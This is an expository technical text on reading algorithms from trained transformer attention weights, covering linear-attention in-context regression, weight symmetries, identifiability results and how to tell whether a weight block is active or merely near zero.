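# Reading Algorithms from Trained Transformer Weights: Which Parameter Blocks Do the Work

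## Attention weights, prompts and hand-written constructions

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of items, called tokens, and updates each one with information from the others. Today's large language models are transformers. Attention is the step that moves information between tokens, and what it moves depends on matrices of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights bit by bit until the outputs are good. Nobody chooses their values, and in a large network nobody knows what most of them do. The field that tries to find out is called mechanistic interpretability.

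For a few small tasks, researchers have worked out by hand the weights that would make a transformer carry out a known algorithm. They can then train a transformer of the same shape on the same task and compare the two sets of weights.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes behavioural study as the study of input-output pairs on a finite test set. The weights, by contrast, determine the output on every input, including untested ones. This difference matters in practice because, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, developers and users still discover capabilities of large models years after training. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add that explanations which leave out the parameters make it hard to predict how a network will behave on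 data unlike the data studied. Having the weights is still far from understanding them, and a hand-written solution helps because it gives the reader an example of what to look for.

### One prompt

In-context learning means solving a new task from examples in the input, with no change to the weights. A language model that receives three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word, will often translate the fourth. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, study a version with numbers in place of words. Suppose a hidden rule turns two features into a label, $y = 2x_1 - x_2$. A prompt gives three worked examples and a fourth item whose label is missing:

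$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&2\\0&1&1&1\\2&-1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Each column of this prompt matrix is a token, with its features on top and its label at the bottom. With $d$ features and $n$ examples, the matrix has $d+1$ rows and $n+1$ columns. The last column is the query token. Its label slot holds a zero, which the network should replace with the answer, here 3.

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues trained the network with a new hidden rule for every prompt. They drew the rule's coefficients from a normal distribution and the features uniformly between −1 and 1, mostly with ten features and ten examples. Since no rule repeats, memorising rules doesn't help. Only a procedure that works out the rule from the prompt lowers the error across tasks, and that procedure has to be in the weights.

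### One attention head, merged into two matrices

An attention head has four weight matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ together set how strongly token $j$ attends to token $i$, through the score $z_i^\top W_K^\top W_Q z_j$, where $z_i$ is the $i$-th column of $Z$. The value matrix $W_V$ picks out what to copy from the attended token, and the output matrix $W_O$ determines where in the attending token the copy lands. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two jobs are separable, and that the four matrices only ever act in pairs. One can therefore multiply each pair out:

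$$Q = W_K^\top W_Q, \qquad P = W_O W_V.$$

$Q$ is the query-key matrix and $P$ is the value-output matrix. Running a large model with these merged matrices instead of their separate factors would waste computation, but the merged matrices are better for reading the algorithm because many different pairs of factors have the same product, as *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains.

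In an ordinary transformer the scores pass through the softmax function. It exponentiates them and scales the results so that the weights one token places on all the others are positive and add up to one. Linear attention drops the softmax and uses the raw scores, which may be negative. In the notation of Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, one layer then replaces $Z$ by

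$$Z + \tfrac{1}{n}\, P Z M\,(Z^\top Q Z).$$

The bracket is a table of scores, one for each pair of tokens. $M$, the mask, is an identity matrix with its last diagonal entry set to zero. Written for a single token, the update is easier to see:

$$z_j \;\leftarrow\; z_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(z_i^\top Q z_j)\; P z_i.$$

Each example $i$ sends the message $Pz_i$, weighted by its score. The mask stops the sum at $n$, so the query token receives messages from the examples but sends none. The factor $1/n$ turns the sum into an average. According to *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026), this makes the layer correspond to algorithms that average over a batch of samples.

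The leading "$Z +$" is the residual addition. Each layer adds its result to its input instead of overwriting it, so the examples remain available to the next layer. The answer slot starts at zero and accumulates a contribution from each layer.

For the prompt above, let $Q$ have a 2×2 identity matrix in its top left corner, let $P$ have a 1 in its bottom right corner, and let every other entry be zero. The query's scores with the three examples are then the inner products of their features: 2, 1 and 3. The messages are the labels 2, −1 and 1. The answer slot receives $(4 - 1 + 3)/3 = 2$, where the right answer is 3. (These weights carry out a single step of gradient descent, hence an answer in the right direction and short of the mark.)

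Theorists prefer linear attention mostly for convenience. Its output is a polynomial in the input and the weights, so they can often solve for the best weights exactly. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives this as its first justification, and also cites an experiment by von Oswald and colleagues in which one linear head did at least as well as two softmax heads on linear regression. That result gives some support for using linear attention to study regression, but little for using it to study language. Theorists still use the simplification, and *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) takes it further, leaving a single merged matrix to train.

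### What each block would do

In this token layout, every row and column of $Q$ and $P$ belongs to either the features or the label, which divides each matrix into four blocks. In the block names below, the first word refers to the part of the attended token that the block uses. The second refers to the part of the attending token that enters the score (in $Q$) or receives the message (in $P$).

| Block | In $Q$, if not zero | In $P$, if not zero |
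|---|---|---|
| Feature to feature | Top left, $d \times d$. The score depends on how the two tokens' features match. | Top left, $d \times d$. The layer changes the features, using the attended features. |
| Feature to label | Top right, $d \times 1$. The attended features count in proportion to the attending token's label. | Bottom left, $1 \times d$. The layer adds a weighted sum of the attended features to the label slot. |
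| Label to feature | Bottom left, $1 \times d$. The attended label counts, by an amount that depends on the attending token's features. | Top right, $d \times 1$. The layer adds the attended label to the features, along one fixed direction. |
| Label to label | Bottom right, a single number. The score depends on the product of the two labels. | Bottom right, a single number. The layer copies the attended label, scaled, into the label slot. |

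The two mixed blocks swap corners between $Q$ and $P$, because the attended token multiplies $Q$ from the left and $P$ from the right. This is easy to get wrong when looking at a plot.

The worked example used only the feature-to-feature block of $Q$ and the label-to-label block of $P$. Putting the row $(1, 0)$ into the feature-to-label block of $P$ changes the messages to 3, −1 and 2, and the answer from 2 to 11/3. A block is active if setting it to zero changes the output on the task, as it does here, and inert otherwise. The feature-to-label block also explains why Zhang and colleagues can leave out the mask. Without a mask, the query token also sends itself a message, but its label is zero, so the message adds nothing to the answer slot as long as the feature-to-label block of $P$ is zero.

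The experimenter chooses the layout of each token, which determines how the weight matrices divide into blocks. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025), each token also has room for a running estimate of the hidden rule and for a constant 1. The matrices therefore split into more blocks, but the prediction depends on only three of them, one in the value-output matrix and two in the query-key matrix. A language model has no such predefined layout, because its tokens first pass through a learned embedding. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole internal space, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. An individual row of a matrix in such a model therefore has no particular meaning. Comparing block by block works in small regression models largely because the experimenter decided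 in advance what each row would represent, such as the label in the last row.

### Constructions, and the step from "can" to "does"

A construction is a set of weights written by hand and proved to make a network carry out a stated algorithm. It can be very short. For example, a softmax head can compute the fraction of tokens that carry some yes-or-no mark if its query and key weights are zero and its value weights copy the mark as a 1 or a 0. The zero weights make all scores equal, so the head averages the marks over all tokens, and that average is the fraction. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, describe a programming language whose programs compile into heads of this kind, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) collects many more constructions.

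A construction proves that a transformer can implement an algorithm, but leaves open whether training will find those weights. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can compute with the results of training, and found that predictions that a task is easy held up much less well than predictions that a task is hard. Parity, deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, is easy according to three of the theories. Yet the small transformers trained on it failed to fit even their training data, which points to an obstacle in the training itself.

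Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) give a cleaner demonstration in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, where the task is to decide which points in a graph have a path between them. They prove that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can do this exactly on graphs of diameter up to $3^L$, by an algorithm equivalent to taking powers of the graph's adjacency matrix. A model trained on graphs within that limit learns the algorithm. When too many training graphs exceed the limit, the same architecture learns a crude rule based on how many neighbours each point has, even though it could still implement the algorithm.

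Some claims are of intermediate strength. Ahn and colleagues prove that, for a single linear layer trained on regression, weights implementing an algorithm reach the lowest possible training error, but they don't show that training finds those weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that an idealised form of training does find them, given infinitely small steps and a suitable starting point. Neither theorem covers a particular network trained in the ordinary way, so identifying the algorithm in such a network requires inspecting the network itself.

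### Reading a trained matrix

Interpreting trained weights starts with knowing which entries training could change. Some analyses fix most blocks at zero to make the mathematics tractable. In others, the blocks start at zero and provably stay there, as in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*. Neither kind of zero counts as a discovery. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, state that every entry of their $P$ and $Q$ was trainable, so their near-zero blocks provide some evidence.

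The next step is to multiply the trained factors together to get $Q$ and $P$, then bring these to a common scale, since one matrix can grow while the other shrinks without changing the function. Von Oswald and colleagues divide the trained $Q$ by the mean of its diagonal and multiply $P$ by the same number. Sign conventions also need to be matched. Ahn and colleagues take the prediction to be the negative of the answer slot, so their $Q$ has a minus sign where the $Q$ in Zhang and colleagues has a plus.

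The next step is to plot both matrices as colour grids next to the construction and compare them entry by entry. There is no agreed threshold for "near zero", and much of the published comparison is by eye. Summary numbers can hide a large stray entry. Wang and colleagues track the average absolute value of the entries of $P$ that should be zero. Their $P$ is 9 by 9 with one entry expected to be large, so one stray entry of 0.8 among the other 80 would raise that average by only 0.01. They also plot the full matrices, where such an entry would stand out.

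Even if a trained network resembles the construction in a picture, a functional comparison is still needed to test whether the two give similar outputs and react similarly to changed inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues ran both on 10,000 new tasks and measured the distance between their predictions. They also compared the derivatives of the predictions with respect to the query's features, and repeated the tests on inputs larger or smaller than any in training. Finally, they averaged the two sets of weights, after rescaling, and measured whether the averaged network still performed as well. They added this check because, as they acknowledge, two networks can agree on the other measures and still run different algorithms. Two networks can also agree on every tested input even though their weights differ. For example, if the second feature of every test query is zero, the column of $Q$ that multiplies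 it could hold any values without changing the outputs on those queries.

The final, direct test of a block is to set it to zero and run the network again. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies this test to single weights. Removing a weight that is active according to an explanation should hurt performance, and removing an inactive one should change nothing. Removing blocks one at a time is not enough, because two blocks may do the same job, and either can then make up for the loss of the other. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that the supposedly unused parts of a network can be removed in any combination, including those chosen to do the most damage. Even then, the result holds only for the inputs tested. In a network this small, algebra can sometimes give a stronger result by showing that an entry cannot affect the output, whatever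 its value.

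## What a function leaves open about its attention weights

Before comparing a trained matrix with a construction, it helps to know which differences between them could change the function. For one layer of linear attention, a few lines of algebra show most of this. Softmax attention and deeper networks need harder results, some of which are still conjectures.

### Rescaling, and why softmax rules it out

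One layer of linear attention adds $\frac{1}{n}PZM(Z^\top QZ)$ to the prompt matrix. Multiplying $Q$ by any nonzero number $c$ and dividing $P$ by the same number leaves this unchanged:

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\frac{1}{c}P\Big)ZM\big(Z^\top (cQ)Z\big)=\frac{1}{n}\,PZM\,(Z^\top QZ).$$

The rescaling symmetry multiplies every score by $c$ and divides every message by $c$. Since $c$ can be negative, setting $c=-1$ flips the sign of both matrices. A trained $Q$ and $P$ that both have the opposite sign from the construction therefore agree with it. If only one of them has the opposite sign, the layer subtracts what it should add, so it does not match the construction.

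With a single feature the matrices are 2 by 2. Suppose the hidden rule is $y=2x$, so that the right answer for the query below is 2:

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\2&4&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The query's scores with the two examples are 1 and 2, and the messages to the answer slot are 0.8 and 1.6, so the answer is $(1\cdot 0.8+2\cdot 1.6)/2=2$. The table repeats the calculation for two other values of $c$. Its last two columns use softmax attention with the same matrices.

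| $c$ | Entry of $Q$ | Entry of $P$ | Scores | Messages | Linear answer | Softmax weights | Softmax answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1, 2 | 0.8, 1.6 | 2 | 0.27, 0.73 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2, 4 | 0.4, 0.8 | 2 | 0.12, 0.88 | 0.75 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.4 | −1, −2 | −0.8, −1.6 | 2 | 0.73, 0.27 | −1.02 |

With linear attention, the entries 1 and 0.4 mean little on their own, since they could be 100 and 0.004 without changing the function. Their product is 0.4 in every row, and this product is the step size of the algorithm. Rescaling also leaves the ratio between two entries of the same matrix unchanged, so we can meaningfully compare the sizes of two blocks of $Q$, but not the sizes of $P$ and $Q$.

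The starting weights strongly influence the value of $c$ at which training ends. Since the loss $L$ is the same for every $(cQ, P/c)$, its derivative with respect to $c$ is zero. At $c=1$ this gives $\langle\nabla_Q L,Q\rangle=\langle\nabla_P L,P\rangle$, where the brackets denote the sum of entrywise products. If training takes infinitely small steps, the sum of squared entries of $Q$ changes at a rate of minus twice the left side, and that of $P$ at minus twice the right side, so the difference $\|Q\|^2-\|P\|^2$ stays constant. If the two sums start out equal and the product ends at 0.4, both entries in the example end at about 0.63, or both at −0.63.

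In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) work out every such conserved quantity for a layer of softmax attention. These quantities link a head's query weights to its key weights, and its value weights to its output weights. Real training takes finite steps, and in a language model trained that way, Nguyen and Montúfar found that the quantities stayed roughly constant while the loss fell, but drifted for some blocks over long training.

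Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, removes most of the freedom. It favours the $c$ that minimises $c^2\|Q\|^2+\|P\|^2/c^2$, which gives both matrices the same norm, but it doesn't determine their joint sign.

The proof in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* handles this freedom more directly, by fixing one entry of the query-key matrix at −1. The paper's experiment trains this entry too, and the trained weights match the construction only up to a factor $\alpha$. The large query-key block is $\alpha$ times the identity, and the large value-output block is $-0.4/\alpha$ times the identity, where 0.4 is the step size. $\alpha$ can be positive or negative, depending on the random starting weights.

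Softmax breaks the symmetry, as the last column of the table shows. Doubling $Q$ raises the second example's share of the attention weight from 73% to 88%, and a very large $Q$ would give it nearly all the weight. No change to $P$, including dividing it by 2, can compensate for this on every prompt. If a prompt's two examples have identical features, their scores tie and each gets half the weight whatever $c$ is, so the answer stays the same only if the bottom row of $P$ does. But with that row unchanged, doubling $Q$ changes the answer to the prompt above from 1.38 to 1.50.

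### Change of basis within a head

The four factors $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ have far more freedom than the merged matrices. For any invertible matrix $C$, the replacement

$$W_K\to C\,W_K,\qquad W_Q\to (C^{-1})^\top W_Q$$

leaves $Q=W_K^\top W_Q$ as it was, because $C^\top$ and its inverse cancel. The same works for $W_V$ and $W_O$. This is a change of basis within a head. It gives the head's internal coordinates a new meaning, but nothing outside the head depends on them. Here is one for the $Q$ of the example:

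$$W_K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\; W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad W_K=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\; W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of these matrices correspond to the feature and the label. The new key matrix has two ones in its label column, but their contributions cancel in the product, where the label row of $Q$ is still zero, so the head doesn't use the attended label in its scores. A plot of the key matrix alone would suggest that it does, which is why one plots the products instead of the separate query and key matrices.

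Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, prove that there is no other freedom in the factors as long as the product has the highest rank the head's size allows. Any two factorisations of the same product then differ by exactly one matrix $C$. For a head with 64 internal dimensions, $C$ has 4,096 entries that one can choose almost at will. (In the small example the rank is lower than the head's size, so there is even more freedom. The second row of the original $W_K$ meets only zeros in $W_Q$ and could hold anything.)

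Softmax rules out rescaling $Q$ against $P$ but not a change of basis, which leaves every attention score the same. A change of basis does alter the gradients of the weights, whose sizes engineers often use to decide which heads a model can do without. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) tested the simplest change of basis, multiplying some heads' query weights by a number and dividing their key weights by it. The outputs stayed the same, but the query weights' gradients were divided by that number and the key weights' gradients were multiplied by it. Across 66 tests on language classifiers, the top three heads by gradient size before and after the change typically had only one head in common. In the most extreme pruning test, two versions of one model with identical predictions each lost 22 heads, 4 of which differed, and ended up with accuracies of 51% and 95%. Kim also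 proves that, under mild conditions, rescaling alone can produce any gradient-based ranking of the heads. Rankings based on switching heads off and measuring the output did not change.

Some language models use rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text. The merged matrix is then different for each distance between two tokens. Kim notes that this rules out many changes of basis, but still allows multiplying the queries by a constant and dividing the keys by the same constant.

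### When the function determines the weights

Could two quite different pairs of merged matrices still compute the same function? For one layer of linear attention, the answer is almost always no. Henry and colleagues prove that if two pairs $(Q,P)$ and $(Q',P')$ give the same output on all inputs of two or more tokens, then one pair is a rescaling of the other, with two exceptions. (They leave out the residual addition, but for a single layer this makes no difference, since both networks add the same $Z$.)

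The proof compares polynomials. The update of token 1 contains the term $(z_2^\top Qz_1)\,Pz_2$, which is the score $z_2^\top Qz_1$ times the message $Pz_2$ from token 2. Polynomials factor into irreducible ones in only one way, up to constant factors, much as whole numbers factor into primes. If $Q$ has rank two or more, the score is irreducible. Two such products can then be equal only if one score is a constant multiple of the other and the messages differ by the inverse constant. A similar argument works if $P$ has rank two or more.

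The first exception arises when both matrices have rank one. The score is then a product $(k\cdot z_i)(q\cdot z_j)$ and the message is $h\,(v\cdot z_i)$, for some vectors $k$, $q$, $h$ and $v$. Swapping $k$ and $v$ changes nothing, because the two brackets containing $z_i$ only ever appear multiplied together. The 2-by-2 example is a case of this. The swap gives

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.4&0\end{pmatrix},$$

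with scores 2 and 4, messages 0.4 and 0.8, and once again the answer 2. The original weights used the feature-to-feature block of $Q$ and the label-to-label block of $P$. The swapped ones use the label-to-feature block of $Q$ and the feature-to-label block of $P$. So the two versions compute the same function and have no active block in common. A regression experiment with a single feature can't tell them apart from the outputs. With two or more features, the construction for gradient descent has an identity matrix of rank at least two in $Q$, and the problem disappears.

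The second exception is the function that is zero everywhere. It requires only one of the two matrices to be zero, and the other can be anything. If $P=0$, for example, $Q$ may have striking structure that has no effect on the function. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) describe the same situation in feed-forward networks in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*. If all the weights leading out of a neuron are zero, the weights leading into it can take any values, including zero, without changing the function.

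Randomly chosen weights fall under these exceptions with probability zero when tokens have two or more entries. Mathematicians say that such a result holds for generic weights. For tokens with ten features and a label, the four factors of a full-sized head have 484 entries in total, and the merged matrices have 242. By the formula in Henry and colleagues, the function can vary in 241 independent directions, one fewer than the number of entries in the merged matrices because of $c$.

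For one layer with softmax, they prove the stronger result that the merged matrices have no freedom, not even a rescaling, unless the function is zero.

### Several layers and several heads

For deep linear attention with one head per layer and no residual additions, Henry and colleagues show that generic weights have exactly three symmetries. The first is a change of basis within each head. The second applies an invertible matrix to one layer's output and undoes it in the next layer. The third rescales one layer and compensates in another. Each layer's output is cubic in its input, so doubling the first layer's output multiplies the second layer's output by eight, and dividing the second layer's value-output matrix by eight restores the original function.

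Residual additions break the scaling symmetry, as Henry and colleagues remark, but only between layers. Doubling what the first layer adds to $Z$ doesn't double $Z$ itself. Within a layer, replacing $(Q,P)$ by $(cQ,P/c)$ still leaves the output unchanged, because the layer adds $Z$ outside the product. The scale $c$ can therefore be chosen separately for each layer of a regression transformer.

Residual additions also create new ambiguities. A layer with $P=0$ passes its input on unchanged, so if one of two layers has $P=0$, the network computes the same function whichever layer it is. Shahverdi and colleagues mention this kind of effect as a reason for leaving residual additions out of their theory.

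With several heads, one can obviously permute the heads. Linear heads allow much more. Take two heads with matrices $(Q_1,P_1)$ and $(Q_2,P_2)$ that are wide enough for their query-key and value-output matrices to have any rank. Replace them by

$$\big(Q_1+Q_2,\ \tfrac12(P_1+P_2)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\big(Q_1-Q_2,\ \tfrac12(P_1-P_2)\big).$$

When we multiply this out, the cross terms cancel and the sum of the two heads is unchanged. Any other invertible mixture also preserves the sum, as long as the inverse mixture is applied to the $P$ matrices. Rescaling is the one-head case. So for linear attention with several heads, it makes little sense to ask what one head does by itself.

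Softmax also removes the mixing. Nguyen and Montúfar prove this for one layer of multi-head attention and for grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own query weights but share key and value weights to save memory. Near a given set of weights, the only other weights that compute the same function come from changes of basis. Each group has one change of basis for its query-key side and one for its value-output side, and all heads in the group share them.

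The theorem requires that all the factors have full rank and that no two heads have the same query-key product. The second condition is needed because two heads with the same product attend in the same way. Only the sum of their value-output matrices then matters, so any amount could be moved from one head's matrix to the other's without changing the function. The result is local. It describes the neighbourhood of a set of weights and doesn't exclude equivalent weights far away, such as those with two heads exchanged.

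Nobody has a proof for deep softmax networks. Henry and colleagues conjecture that softmax removes the scale factors and leaves the other two symmetries. They tested this on two-layer networks with internal widths from 3 to 10 by numerically estimating the number of independent directions in which the function can vary. The estimate matched their prediction at every width. Shahverdi and colleagues still list the question as open. All of these results concern attention layers alone, but a language model also has feed-forward layers and normalisation.

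### Entries the task never reads

The theorem for one linear layer assumes that every input can occur and that every output counts. It doesn't really need all inputs, because the values of a polynomial on any small box determine it everywhere. It fails, however, if the task holds part of the input at a fixed value or ignores part of the output, and in-context regression does both. The query's label slot always contains zero, and the experimenter looks only at the answer slot. Writing $p^\top$ for the bottom row of $P$ and $z_q$ for the query token, the prediction is

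$$\hat y=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (z_i^\top Q z_q)\,(p^\top z_i),\qquad z_q=\begin{pmatrix}x_q\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last column of $Q$ always multiplies the zero in $z_q$. The rows of $P$ above the last one write into slots that nobody looks at. These are unread entries. With $d$ features there are $d+1$ of them in $Q$ and $d(d+1)$ in $P$, together $(d+1)^2$, which is exactly half of all the entries. In terms of blocks, the feature-to-label and label-to-label blocks of $Q$ are unread, and so are the feature-to-feature and label-to-feature blocks of $P$. (The section on value prediction in reinforcement learning counts the unread entries for a different task.)

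The factoring argument from the theorem still works for the other half. If the first $d$ columns of $Q$ have rank at least two, the predictions over the whole task determine these columns and the bottom row of $P$ up to a single number $c$. So a match between a trained layer and a construction can be effectively unique in this half, but it is uninformative in the unread half.

The loss gradient of an unread entry is exactly zero. For the entry of $Q$ in row $a$ and column $b$,

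$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial Q_{ab}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (z_i)_a\,(p^\top z_i)\,(z_q)_b,$$

and in the last column the final factor is the zero in the query's label slot. The entries of $P$ above the bottom row don't appear in $\hat y$ at all. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss contains these derivatives as a factor, so it vanishes too. It does so for every single prompt, whatever the values of the other weights, and not just on average. If training adjusts $Q$ and $P$ directly and uses no weight decay, an unread entry ends with the same value it started with, down to the last digit.

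The outcome is different if training adjusts the four factors. The last column of $Q$ is $W_K^\top$ times the last column of $W_Q$. That column of $W_Q$ gets no gradient, but training changes $W_K$ to fit other entries, which also changes the product. An unread entry of the merged matrix can then drift to any value, again with no effect on the predictions.

Whether an entry is unread depends on the task and on the network's depth. In a two-layer network, the second layer uses features that the first has updated, and the query's label slot is no longer zero by then. Most entries that are unread in a single layer therefore matter in the first of two. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, the last token of every training prompt has zeros in its first $d+1$ slots, so the first $d+1$ columns of the query-key matrix are unread. But when the trained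 network generates several steps in a row, its own outputs become inputs, and their first slots are only as close to zero as training has made them, so columns that had no effect in training could then affect the result.

With softmax, the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output can also be a combination of entries. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a one-layer transformer to imitate a simpler "teacher" network, such as a convolution layer that averages over fixed groups of image patches. Each position has to attend equally to the $K$ positions in its group and not to the rest. In the paper's solution, the score is $C_2$ for a position in the group and $-C_3$ for any other. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so only the sum $C_2+C_3$ matters. A matrix with 5 at the group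 positions and 0 elsewhere gives the same output as one with 0 at the group positions and −5 elsewhere, though the two look like opposites in a plot. This is consistent with the uniqueness theorem for softmax because the position codes here are fixed and can't take arbitrary values.

Training settles this somewhat by accident. The softmax gradients for one attending position sum to zero, so if all its scores start at zero, their sum stays zero. With 36 positions and groups of 4, this makes $C_2$ eight times $C_3$.

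### Why a block is near zero

A trained block can be near zero for at least five reasons, and a plot looks much the same for all of them.

| Reason | In training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Unread | The gradient is exactly zero for every prompt. | Set the block to large random values. The predictions don't change at all. |
| Started at zero and kept there | The gradient averages to zero as long as the block is zero. | Restart training with the block slightly away from zero and see where it goes. |
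| Driven to zero by the loss | The block starts elsewhere and shrinks. | Train from several nonzero starts without weight decay. The block returns to zero each time, and raising it in the trained network increases the error. |
| Shrunk by weight decay | The loss pushes the block weakly or not at all, and decay does the rest. | Train again without weight decay. The block stays well away from zero. |
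| Small but used | The block settles at a small value. | Set it to zero. The error goes up. |

The usual test for whether a block is active is to set it to zero, but this detects only the last case. In the other four, the block is already near zero, so removing it has almost no effect. Telling those four apart requires putting nonzero values into the block or retraining the network.

Unlike unread blocks, the blocks that start at zero and stay there would change the predictions if they had other values. In the 2-by-2 example, a nonzero bottom left entry of $Q$ would make the score depend on the attended label. With one worked example at $x=1$ and a query at $x=1$, if the hidden rule is $y=2x$, the prediction is 0.8 instead of 2, and the gradient of half the squared error with respect to this entry is −1.92. If the rule is $y=-2x$, the prediction is −0.8 instead of −2, and the gradient is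 +1.92. Both rules are equally likely, so the gradients average to zero and the entry stays at zero.

*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* proves a lemma of this kind for its own, larger matrices. If all but three blocks start at zero, the average gradient of the others is zero and stays zero throughout training, because the features and hidden rules follow normal distributions centred on zero. But the lemma has little bearing on ordinary training, where a finite batch contains the two kinds of rule in slightly unequal numbers and nudges the blocks off zero. The lemma doesn't show whether the loss then pushes them back, since a gradient is zero at a maximum as well as at a minimum.

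The paper's experiment is more informative on this point, because it starts from random weights. With ten features, 20 examples per prompt and 750 training steps, everything except the blocks of the construction ended near zero. For blocks that affect the training loss, this is evidence that minimizing the loss pushes them toward zero. But 242 of the 484 entries of the query-key matrix have no effect on the training loss, so its gradient cannot have changed them. If they are near zero at the end, either they started small or weight decay shrank them.

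Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report a similar-sounding but weaker result. Their tokens consist of features stacked on a position code, so their matrices also split into blocks. When they trained all the blocks, only the feature-copying block of the value matrix and the position-to-position block of the query-key matrix changed substantially. They describe the others as hardly changed from their initial values. This is an observation about one figure, not a theorem, and it concerns how far the blocks moved, not how large they should be. A block that starts at zero and hardly moves ends near zero even if it has almost no effect on the loss. The paper then fixes these blocks at zero for its proofs, so the proofs don't show whether training would have driven them to zero from a different start.

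If training is long, weight decay can shrink unread entries until they look like zeros the algorithm requires. In its simplest form, weight decay multiplies each weight by a number slightly below one at every step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.1, that number is 0.9999. After 750 steps an unread entry still has 93% of its starting value, and after 50,000 steps it has less than 1%. So the same network trained on the same task can have random noise in its unread blocks after a short run and values near zero after a long one.

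Blocks that are small but used are the most likely to be misread, partly because of rescaling. With $c=100$, the example has an entry of 100 in $Q$ and 0.004 in $P$. $P$ would look empty on a shared colour scale, yet setting its 0.004 entry to zero changes the answer from 2 to 0. Bringing both matrices to a common scale fixes this case, but it doesn't help when a small weight multiplies a large input or when the effects of many small entries add up. Those cases require removing the whole block and measuring the error.

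## Linear regression with one attention layer: weights that match a gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues trained one layer of linear attention on linear regression and compared the result with their own hand-written weights, which make the layer take one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. The two sets of weights match closely, and this is the best-known match between trained and hand-written attention weights. Later theorems explain it, at least for the half of the weights that affects the predictions.

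### The construction, block by block

Gradient descent fits a linear model by starting from a guess $w_0$ for its coefficients and moving it in the direction that lowers the squared error fastest. For the $n$ examples in a prompt, the error and the first step are

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n (w^\top x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad w_1=w_0+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i-w_0^\top x_i)\,x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The new model's prediction for the query is

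$$w_1^\top x_q=w_0^\top x_q+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i^\top x_q)\;\eta\,(y_i-w_0^\top x_i).$$

The sum has the same form as a linear attention update, a score times a message for each example. The score $x_i^\top x_q$ requires an identity matrix in the feature-to-feature block of $Q$. The message is $\eta$ times the error of the initial guess on example $i$, which requires $\eta$ in the label-to-label block of $P$ and $-\eta w_0^\top$ in its feature-to-label block:

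$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-\eta w_0^\top&\eta\end{pmatrix}.$$

The query's label slot must contain the remaining term, $w_0^\top x_q$, from the start. In the experiments that slot holds zero, so $w_0=0$ and the feature-to-label block is zero. This leaves only the identity in $Q$ and the scalar $\eta$ in $P$.

The examples in the first section's prompt have features $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ and labels 2, −1 and 1. With $\eta=1$, the step gives $w_1=\frac13[2(1,0)-(0,1)+(1,1)]=(1,0)$. The prediction for the query $(2,1)$ is therefore 2, which matches the attention calculation. The step lowers $L$ from 1 to 1/3, while $L$ is 0 at the hidden rule, $(2,-1)$.

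Von Oswald and colleagues write $P$ with the opposite sign and negate the answer slot at the end. With their sign, the layer also subtracts the new model's predictions from the examples' labels, leaving the remaining errors as input for a second layer. In a one-layer network, no later layer uses those updated labels, so the sign makes no difference.

### Comparing the trained layer with the construction

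Training used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with 2,048 new tasks at every step and no weight decay. All weights started close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

The construction has one free parameter, the step size. Von Oswald and colleagues set it by line search, keeping the value with the lowest average error on 10,000 tasks. They didn't use the trained weights in this search, so they couldn't have tuned the step size to make the two networks match.

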